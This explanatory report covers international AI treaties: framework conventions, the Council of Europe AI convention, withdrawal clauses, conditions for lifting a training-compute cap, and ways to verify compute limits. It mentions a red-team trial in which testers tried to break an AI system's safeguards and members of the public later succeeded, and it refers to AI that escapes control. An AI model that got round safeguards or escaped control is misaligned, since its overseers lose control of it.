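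Something like this split has since happened, though it is weaker than feared. WAICO brings together China and mostly developing countries, while a Council of Europe convention on AI has attracted mostly European and other rich countries. Georgia has signed both, which was easy because neither limits frontier training.

A standing conference would also give smaller countries some assurance of a place in later negotiations. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that such bodies make it harder for states to choose new negotiating partners for every issue. For African governments that complain about meetings held without them, that assurance may matter more than anything in the convention's first text.

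They also argue that governments do not know which AI risks will be the worst or which remedies will work. Because multilateral treaties are hard to amend, a detailed treaty rushed through now could fix a bad rule in place for decades. Broad duties set only a minimum, so ambitious governments can go further at home while they wait for evidence.

### The objections, and a hybrid remedy

Villalobos and Maas take several objections seriously. Some governments will treat the convention's minimum requirements as all they need to do. Protocols often take years, and AI's dangers may arrive sooner than those of climate change or be harder to repair. They also cite Nele Matz-Lück, another legal scholar, who argues that resorting to a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so protocol negotiations will probably be slow too. States may ratify the vague convention and then refuse every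 protocol that would give it substance, leaving the public with the false impression that AI is being regulated.

The proposed hybrid convention would itself set detailed duties where states already agree. These would include bans on some very advanced systems, such as those that plan over long periods or may pursue goals their developers did not intend. Verification would begin immediately. The convention would also list the protocols members must negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and could make access to markets or to AI's benefits conditional on compliance.

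Including a ban on long-range planning in the convention itself would make the convention stronger but harder to join. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions as evidence of common ground, but supporting "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI does not commit a government to a ban. This ban would be among the most contested rules in the treaty because developers are competing to build agents that can plan over longer periods. A deadline can also force governments to meet without making them agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste regulated shipments in detail in the convention itself but left liability for accidents to a protocol. The parties adopted that protocol in 1999, but it still has too few ratifications to take effect.

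### Nine possible protocols

The fullest sketch of what the protocols might contain comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention with three objectives and suggest nine possible protocols:

| Objective | Possible protocols |
| --- | --- |
| Realise and share the benefits of AI | Access to AI; global public goods; benefit sharing |
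| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation; military AI |
| Make legitimate decisions about AI's future | Decision-making; global dialogue |

The first protocol would cover public safety, because the risks are severe and nobody knows how soon they will arrive. It might sort AI into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international coordination. Riskier ones would need licences based on common safety standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until adequate safety measures existed. A council would take the main political decisions with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes.

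The licensing tier resembles national implementation and would limit states' sovereignty fairly little. The joint laboratory would demand much more, because a country with a leading developer would have to hand over its most valuable AI work to a project it shared with rivals. If the council could also decide by majority vote which systems belonged in that tier, it would be a supranational body. Putting such terms in an optional protocol lets a state refuse them but does not make them less demanding for states that accept.

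Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries adopt the safety protocol first, but they want it to apply to every country eventually so that nobody can impose unacceptable risks on everyone else. That goal is hard to reconcile with voluntary membership, and the core group would need some way to persuade or pressure countries that hadn't joined.

On benefit sharing, they make the good point that countries are more likely to promise to redistribute the gains from AI before anyone knows who will receive them. This reasoning applies less well to safety, because a state that is already well ahead knows what it would lose under a limit. The longer the negotiations take, the more states may be in that position.

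### How long the second step takes

Three well-known conventions show how much the delay can vary.

| Subject | Convention: adoption | Convention: entry into force | Protocol: adoption | Protocol: entry into force | Time from first to last date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone (Vienna, Montreal) | March 1985 | September 1988 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate (UN convention, Kyoto) | May 1992 | March 1994 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 12 years 9 months |
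| Tobacco (WHO convention, illicit-trade protocol) | May 2003 | February 2005 | November 2012 | September 2018 | 15 years 4 months |

The Montreal Protocol came quickly partly because of events outside the negotiations. Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the chemicals responsible, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the largest expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute that would let them give up the dangerous product and keep their profits.

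The rules for entry into force also mattered. Montreal needed ratifications from only 11 states, but together they had to represent two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so the protocol could not bind anyone until the largest users had joined. Kyoto required 55 parties, including countries responsible for 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions, so after it rejected the protocol in 2001, the other countries could not reach the threshold without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004.

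Even Montreal's pace could be too slow for AI. At the rate Epoch AI considers most likely, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than five-thousandfold in three years and nine months, so a compute threshold that negotiators chose at the start would be useless by the end. Negotiators could save time by drafting the convention and its first protocols together. Governments did this in 1980, when they adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons along with three protocols. That convention also limits how much a state can refuse, since each member must accept at least two protocols.

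### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

Montreal's negotiators also made its limits quick to change. Normally, a change to a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Under the protocol's adjustment procedure, the parties can vote for deeper or faster cuts in chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind every party six months after formal notice, with no further ratification. In 1987 rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The parties adjusted this in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

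The adjustment procedure applies only to substances already on the list. The parties needed a formal amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. They adopted it in 2016, and the US Senate approved it only in 2022. In an AI protocol, the parties could lower the compute threshold by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to extend the rules to the computing that models use after training or to research on algorithms.

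An adjustment can take away a good deal of a state's sovereignty, even though it looks like a technical correction to a number. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds even states that voted against it. On this one subject, the meeting of the parties fits the definition of a supranational body, although few people would call it one. A government that cannot accept the result has to leave the whole protocol, on a year's notice.

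The procedure also bypasses national legislatures, so a parliament that ratified a 50% cut may be bound by a ban a few years later. American courts have been wary of this kind of delegation. In 2006 an appeals court declined to enforce a different kind of decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, partly because enforcing it would have raised constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body.

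Hathaway would answer that states agreed to the procedure when they joined and can still withdraw. In practice, the parties have also adjusted the limits by consensus, so the voting rule has mattered mainly because it gives them a reason to compromise. But the stakes in AI would be larger. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP could extend a rule from a few laboratories to a large part of the industry, and a country about to catch up with the leaders would suspect that the change was meant to stop it.

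One milder option is to let states opt out of a change. Members of the International Whaling Commission can set catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a country that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and has hunted whales commercially since 1993. An AI protocol with this rule would require states to give up much less sovereignty, but it would probably fail whenever a major AI-developing country disliked the new limit.

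Negotiators could instead write a schedule of falling thresholds into the protocol, so that legislatures approve every step in advance, but nobody knows how fast the thresholds should fall. The most practical compromise may be to allow adjustments within a range that each state accepts when it ratifies, and to require a new ratification for any change outside that range.

### The Council of Europe convention

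The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. People significantly affected by a system must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions.

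*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, November 2025), an assessment for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, describes a choice between strict terms and wide membership. Campaign groups wanted strict duties and outright bans, while the European Commission and many EU members preferred a looser text that more countries would join. They could accept a looser text because the EU's own AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway.

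One of the hardest arguments was over how the treaty should apply to private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, insisted that it cover them only if a state opted in. American negotiators had little choice, since Congress had passed no general law on private AI that they could build on.

The convention largely adopted the opt-in approach for private companies. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", but it has to address the risks either way. In the declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway promises to apply the principles to companies,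 the EU says it will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chooses other measures without specifying them.

The two sides swapped roles on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, reasoning that a government such as China's could not then join without accepting limits on its security services. The EU refused because its members control their own security policy. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that the final text does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. The text also sets out no specific sanctions for governments that break the rules.

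Villalobos and Maas add that the convention exempts national defence and work done before a system is deployed. A private laboratory that lost control of a model during training could therefore fall outside it almost entirely. That limit is reasonable for a human rights treaty, but it makes the convention a precedent for the form of an AI safety agreement, with little bearing on its content.

Governments have been slow to ratify even this convention. By mid-June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). No other ratification had been reported by early December, so the convention was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

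The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the EU counts as one of the five and four more signatories ratified in December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, so the three Council of Europe members would probably have to come from the 15 other countries that have signed.

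Switzerland and Britain, two likely candidates for ratification, are moving slowly. Switzerland intends to ratify, but public consultation on the necessary laws was due to start at the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Swiss government's notice *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that Swiss officials and their advisers focused on voluntary commitments, codes of ethics and standards at a meeting in February. In Britain, a member of the House of Lords was still asking ministers in June when they would ratify, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

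Hoxtell concludes that flexibility made the convention durable and attractive but less effective. He thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump, and he sees a growing risk that the treaty will remain purely European. The four signatures since his report support that concern, because all came from Council of Europe members (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania). He also sees a more hopeful precedent in the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which gradually spread well beyond Europe.

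Once the convention is in force, its conference of the parties could adopt protocols, and the first states to ratify will shape the conference's rules. The EU will probably have the most influence there, even though ratification required almost no restraint beyond existing European law, because complying with the AI Act satisfies the EU's duties under the convention.

### When the important states stay out

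Optional protocols work best when members gain something that outsiders do not. If members of an incident-reporting protocol shared reports only with each other, each new member would make the protocol more useful to the rest, and non-members would learn less about failures in other countries' models. Such a protocol could start with ten countries and grow. The Montreal Protocol created a similar incentive to join by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members.

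A cap on frontier training creates the opposite incentives. Countries that stay out share the safety without limiting their own training, and their developers get a chance to overtake those inside. The countries most willing to join would be those with no frontier laboratories, and a cap without the United States and China would cover very little of the danger even if every other country joined.

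In nuclear inspections too, the states of most concern can stay out of an optional protocol. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991, the IAEA offered states an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, including Japan and Canada, which few people suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. The protocol has still been useful because it makes refusal more conspicuous, but it is weakest against secret weapons programmes like Iraq's, which it was created to detect.

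A benefit-sharing protocol would have the reverse problem, since the poorest countries would gladly join but the richest, which would have to pay for it, might not. Negotiators could link the two protocols, so that countries had to accept the safety protocol to receive help, and the frontier powers had to fund that help to get a worldwide safety rule. Linking them would give up some of the flexibility that made separate protocols appealing, but without the link, each protocol might attract only the countries that had nothing to lose by joining.

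A training cap also needs a demanding rule for entry into force. If it bound nobody until both the United States and China had ratified, neither would have to fall behind while waiting for the other. But either could then block it indefinitely. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify, and it is still not in force. That risk is probably worth taking for a cap on frontier AI, because a cap without one of the two leading powers would do little good and the other would be unlikely to keep to it for long. Incident reporting and common testing methods do not need this condition and should not have to wait for the cap.

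## How easily should a state be able to leave?

Most treaties, like the Montreal Protocol, let a member leave after giving notice. The wording of the withdrawal clause would matter more than usual in an AI agreement, because a state no longer bound by a cap on frontier training could start to overtake the others almost immediately.

### Insurance and temptation

Governments cannot know how an AI agreement will turn out. The limits might prove pointless, a rival might cheat, or a country outside the agreement might catch up. A right to leave insures a government against these outcomes. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) argues that such a right should attract more members and may also persuade them to accept deeper commitments than they would without it.

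The right to leave also makes every member's promise less credible. A government can leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and members that expect their partners to quit have less reason to put effort into complying themselves. Canada gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the period in which emissions counted toward that target.

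Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period had lost a member. These figures offer limited reassurance about a cap on frontier AI, which would require far more of its members than many treaties do.

Long notice periods are the usual compromise, since they keep the right to leave but prevent sudden departures. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those requiring more than 12 months' notice than those requiring exactly 12. About a third of the agreements required exactly 12 months, and a quarter required less. Only about 2% required more, so the finding rests on roughly a dozen treaties.

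Some states will want an easier exit than others. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives up more by joining an agreement that is hard to leave, so it will ask for either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. China fits this description if it expects to catch up with the United States in AI. But American leaders may expect their own lead to grow, in which case both countries would want an easy exit.

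### What happened when states left

Finke surveyed eight cases for guidance on how an AI agreement might end. None of the treaties sets a test for when its purpose has been achieved and it can lapse. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

| Treaty | What it limits | Duration | Notice to leave | Departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Warships | At least to the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
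| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | Unlimited | Three months | None |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | Ozone-depleting chemicals | No end date | One year, after the first four | None |
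| START (1991) | Long-range nuclear weapons | 15 years, renewable | Six months | None; expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Greenhouse gas emissions | No end date | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | All nuclear weapons | Unlimited | One year | None |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty text requires three.)

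Most of the arms control treaties let a member leave only if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member has to give its reasons for leaving, but Helfer notes that it alone decides whether such events have occurred.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it owed only one more day of notice. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the IAEA. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal. By 2003 North Korea had a working reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and it tested a bomb in 2006. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* observes that UN sanctions did not stop the programme.

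The United States has left two major arms control treaties with Moscow. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the country would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. When the notice ran out, Russia abandoned START II, an arms reduction treaty that had not yet come into force. The damage was limited because the two governments had signed a new treaty on nuclear weapons three weeks earlier.

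The other was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also pointed to China, which had never joined and had built many such missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a missile that would have violated it. The United States could test one so soon because the treaty had banned production and flight tests but not research.

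A state can benefit from threatening to leave even if it never does. Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). The United States used actual departures similarly in the 1970s and 1980s, when it left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, pressed them to change, and later rejoined.

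Using data on all treaties registered with the UN, Schmidt found in *Damaged Relations* that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it, although reactions vary a good deal. Helfer argues that a lawful exit harms a state's reputation less than a breach does, provided the state rarely leaves treaties and can point to changed circumstances. This is a difficulty for an AI agreement that relies mainly on reputation, as Finke's would, because an exit clause lets a government escape obligations it would otherwise have to breach, with less harm to its reputation.

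### Finke's plan for ending a limit

Finke's paper considers a scenario in which the NATO countries and China agree to cap the compute used in any training run. Some countries with much weaker but still significant AI industries stay outside the agreement, and nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. The parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time, so they will want to raise the cap in steps once that is safe. Finke calls the trigger for each step a relaxation condition.

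Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom the parties keep, including a plausible way out if they change their minds.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition.
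- Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

The order depends on how much governments fear AI. Finke would expect them to care less about the last three if they feared AI more. The governments least worried about AI will therefore probably insist most on an easy exit, and they are also the most likely to use it.

| Condition for loosening or ending the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
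| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition (all parties must consent) | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
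| Parties write the condition later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

Progress in safety is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to write it into a treaty. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early. An absence of incidents is also weak evidence, because a good record with today's systems is a poor guide to the safety of stronger ones, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident.

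Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The cap would apply from the start and end after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke takes the idea of settling details later from the Vienna Convention on ozone, which set no binding limits at first.

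The plan's weak point is the five-year deadline. Extending the cap requires agreement, so a country that wanted it to end could apparently refuse. Finke suggests that the parties could let a smaller group decide. This would make the cap more durable, but it would bind countries that had voted against extending it, and they could still leave four months later.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up. Leaving it out would probably do less to prevent withdrawal than it seems. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and several communist states left UN agencies in the 1950s. All of them came back within a few years, but that would be more than enough time to train a frontier model.

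### Where four months comes from

The proposed notice period is meant to free the parties from the cap before an outsider with enough chips can build a data centre and catch up. Finke bases it on the record construction time of about four months, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months.

Suppose the outsider needs B months to build, a party detects the project and gives notice D months after construction starts, and the notice period is N months. The party is free to exceed the cap D + N − B months after the outsider is ready to train. If B and N are both four and D is one, the party must wait one month after the outsider is ready. With 12 months' notice, it must wait nine. But if the outsider needs 12 months to build, four months' notice frees the party seven months before the outsider is ready.

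Finke does not say how large the data centre built in four months was. If it was much smaller than a gigawatt, a rival might need longer to build what the cap allowed, and the parties could safely accept a longer notice period. Finke acknowledges that they could also accept one if they tracked chips well enough to detect an outsider's build-up early.

A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied, so most treaties with notice periods require longer. Peacock and colleagues report that the study also found notice periods tend to be longer when members are more tempted to abandon the agreement. States would be more tempted than usual to abandon a cap on frontier AI.

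How long a party should have to wait before leaving depends on its reason. A party threatened by an outsider needs to leave quickly, but one that only wants to get ahead of its partners should have to wait. The agreement could let a party leave after four months if an outsider was visibly building a data centre above an agreed size, and after a year otherwise. Governments would argue about what satellite images showed, but such construction is easier to check than a claim about supreme interests.

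### When the leaving state already has the chips

A cap on training runs does not limit how many chips a country owns, and the United States and China would both keep buying chips to run existing models for customers. Either could therefore start a training run far above the cap on the day its withdrawal notice expired, without building anything first. Its breakout time, the time a state needs to gain a dangerous capability or a decisive lead once it stops complying, would be little more than the length of the run.

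The leaving state could also use the notice period to prepare by gathering data, connecting data centres and testing methods in small runs. After Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, its navy similarly spent the two-year notice period designing battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. It began building the first in November 1937.

The other parties would prepare as well, so several of them might exceed the cap on the same day. Notice would then make a race fairer without preventing it. The race would be fairer only if the parties had similar numbers of chips, because a country with far fewer could not catch up in four months, and probably not in 12.

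*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty with no end date that a state can leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the state must either place its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under approved control outside its territory or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence.

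The draft describes withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty, but a state that withdrew would lose a large part of its computing industry. A small country might ship its best chips abroad under pressure. The United States or China would leave because it thought its supreme interests were at stake, and it is hard to imagine either one giving up its chips then. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is also not very credible.

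The same proposal mentions methods that would not depend on the departing state's cooperation. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the parties could put key data centres in third countries that could seize them. These methods would restrain a departing power far better, but the parties would have to accept them on joining and would give up some sovereignty for as long as they remained members, even if no one ever left.

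### Expiry, withdrawal or an expert body

An expiry date protects sovereignty well, since no government stays bound after it without consenting again. Whether the restraint lasts depends on what happens if the parties disagree about extending it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 that conference made it permanent. New START allowed only one extension of up to five years and expired in February 2026. Finke adds that developers who expected a cap to lapse could spend its last months preparing for its end, and that companies would know exactly when to lobby. An AI cap that continued unless most parties voted to end it would be more durable than one that needed everyone's consent to continue, though it would limit dissenting states' sovereignty more.

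A clause that allows withdrawal for extraordinary events leaves each state more freedom, because a state can invoke it alone and at any time. It also does the least to hold back a state that wants to leave. The main restraint is the notice period, which gives the other members a chance to bargain. The agreement can survive the loss of a small member, but if the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to stay.

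Restraint is strongest when an expert body decides when to raise the cap, because no government can end the limit just by losing patience. This arrangement also takes the most freedom from governments that disagree with the experts about the risks. Finke suggests that the parties could reduce this loss by asking the experts narrow questions, such as whether developers have solved technical problems listed in advance. Governments would still decide which dangers mattered, although they might list the wrong problems.

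Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, a technical body could change the thresholds unless an Executive Council vetoed the change. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Those two countries would therefore control any change, while India or Brazil would have to either accept the new limit or leave and give up their chips.

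## What could two rivals check about each other's AI development?

A notice period gives the other parties time to respond when a state announces it is leaving, but it does not help them against a state that stays in the agreement and secretly breaks it. Each government would want to know that its rival had not trained or used a forbidden model. It would also want to prove its own compliance without revealing model weights, training data, customers' conversations or military secrets.

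These aims conflict no matter who does the checking, so researchers look for checks in which the sensitive information stays in the building and only a short answer leaves. They have suggested many. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and counts up to a hundred in a single proposal.

### Breaking the problem into steps

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the owners and users of large clusters of AI chips first declare what they have and what they use it for. The other parties then have to find the chips, account for the time they spend working, confirm that the declared work took place and followed the rules, and look for undeclared sites.

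A state that wanted to cheat would choose the step that was easiest to get past. If three steps each had a 95% chance of exposing a violation and the fourth had a 30% chance, the whole system would have roughly a 30% chance of catching that state.

Baker and colleagues build the scheme around chips because electricity and algorithms are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm takes up almost no space. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking smaller amounts would intrude on many more organisations, and eventually on consumer hardware.

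### How visible is a run of 10^26 FLOP?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Assume that the developer uses chips like Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that in practice because chips spend time waiting for data. Each chip then does 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and the run needs

10^26 / (4 x 10^14) = 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. Assume also that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling.

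| Length of run | Chips needed | Power draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | about 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 100 days | about 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| One year | about 7,900 | 11 megawatts |

The energy is the same in each case, about 97 gigawatt-hours. The 100-day run draws as much power as roughly 34,000 American homes, and its chips would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each. Newer chips that do more work per watt would reduce both the number of chips and the power draw.

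A training run that draws 41 megawatts would be hard to overlook in a building of its own, but it is small compared with the industry. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5 to 2 million H100s shipped in 2024, so the run's 29,000 chips would be less than 2% of one year's shipments of a single product. In a one-gigawatt data centre with the same chips, the run would take about 4% of the power for 100 days, or all of it for four days. A rival could tell from the electricity bill that the site was able to break the limit, but not whether it had.

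### Finding the chips

Satellite images are the least intrusive way to find chips, because they need nobody's permission. Large data centres have conspicuous cooling equipment and give off heat that shows up in infrared, and data from the power grid can point to unusual demand. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. The 100-day run above would need fewer chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because tens of thousands of data centres exist and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips.

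Sales records reveal more, and they are practical to collect because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Each buyer could enter its chips and their location in a registry and update it after every sale. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set this up in under a year. Inspectors could then follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. The difficulty is that no central body has tracked the millions of chips already in use. The registry would also have to be very accurate, because 2% of a year's H100 sales would be enough chips for the whole forbidden training run.

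The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which is a precedent for rivals sharing the locations of their data centres, though governments may object that this would reveal military targets. Those locations are also far less sensitive than the models inside the data centres.

The next step up is to send inspectors to count the chips, compare a random sample with the registry, and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. Inspections could start as soon as governments allowed them, and Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that is not ready. A chip could instead prove its location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, but it would need a secret key that even a government holding the chip could not extract. They estimate that this is at least two years away. A separate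 secure processor, sealed in a case with the chip, might take one or two years to develop and another to install widely.

The argument is convincing for counting chips but weaker for the steps that follow, because an inspector looking at a rack of chips cannot see what they are computing.

### Accounting for the chips' time

The basic method resembles an audit, in which checkers add up the chip-days available at a site, subtract those used for verified work, and see whether enough remain for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days in 100 days. If the checkers can account for 95% of them, 500,000 are left, about a sixth of what a 10^26 FLOP run needs. Ten such sites would together have enough unexplained chip-days for about one and a half runs, so the margin of error has to be small across the whole country, not just at each site.

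Power meters and other physical sensors can help with the audit. If the chips used more electricity than the developer's declared work should have taken, the declaration is incomplete. Sensors have the advantage of revealing little about a model's design, but they are imprecise, and researchers still lack a reliable way to calculate how much power a given workload should take.

Another option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. During training, many copies of a model work in parallel and constantly share their updates, while copies that serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each copy has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of updates at every training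 step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is more than 100 billion bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving customers needs only about 1 million bytes per second, roughly a hundred thousand times less.

A small prototype built in July 2026 had four chips in two machines. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second. Capping this traffic at one megabyte per second let the permitted text and image generation continue but made training impractically slow, even with a training method designed to send less data.

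The prototype is encouraging, but it used only four chips, far fewer than 29,000. Loading a model at the start exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for that step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the party under inspection install the monitoring software and vouch for its readings, which rivals would accept only with stronger guarantees. Training methods that need less communication could also narrow the gap between training and use. Inspectors cannot use a cap on data transfer to distinguish a permitted chatbot from a forbidden one, so the cap helps much more with limits on training than with limits on use.

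### Confirming the declared work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the work and see whether the result matches. The usual objection is that the checker would need the model and the data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes avoiding this need with network taps, devices that observe the data passing through a cable. A tap can sit on the lines into a data centre or between machines inside it (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*).

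The taps would compute a fingerprint of the traffic, a short number that changes if the data is altered but can't be used to reconstruct it. The rival would receive only the fingerprints, and the developer would keep the data. Later the rival would pick fingerprints at random, and the developer would have to feed the matching data into a sealed computer facility on its own site. Computers supplied by both sides would repeat the work there and compare results, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Only an answer in an agreed format would leave the facility.

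Random sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction f of the records is false, and each check recognises a false record, then n random checks find at least one with probability

1 - (1 - f)^n.

If 1% of the records were false, 300 checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were false, the same chance of finding one would require about 3,000 checks. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

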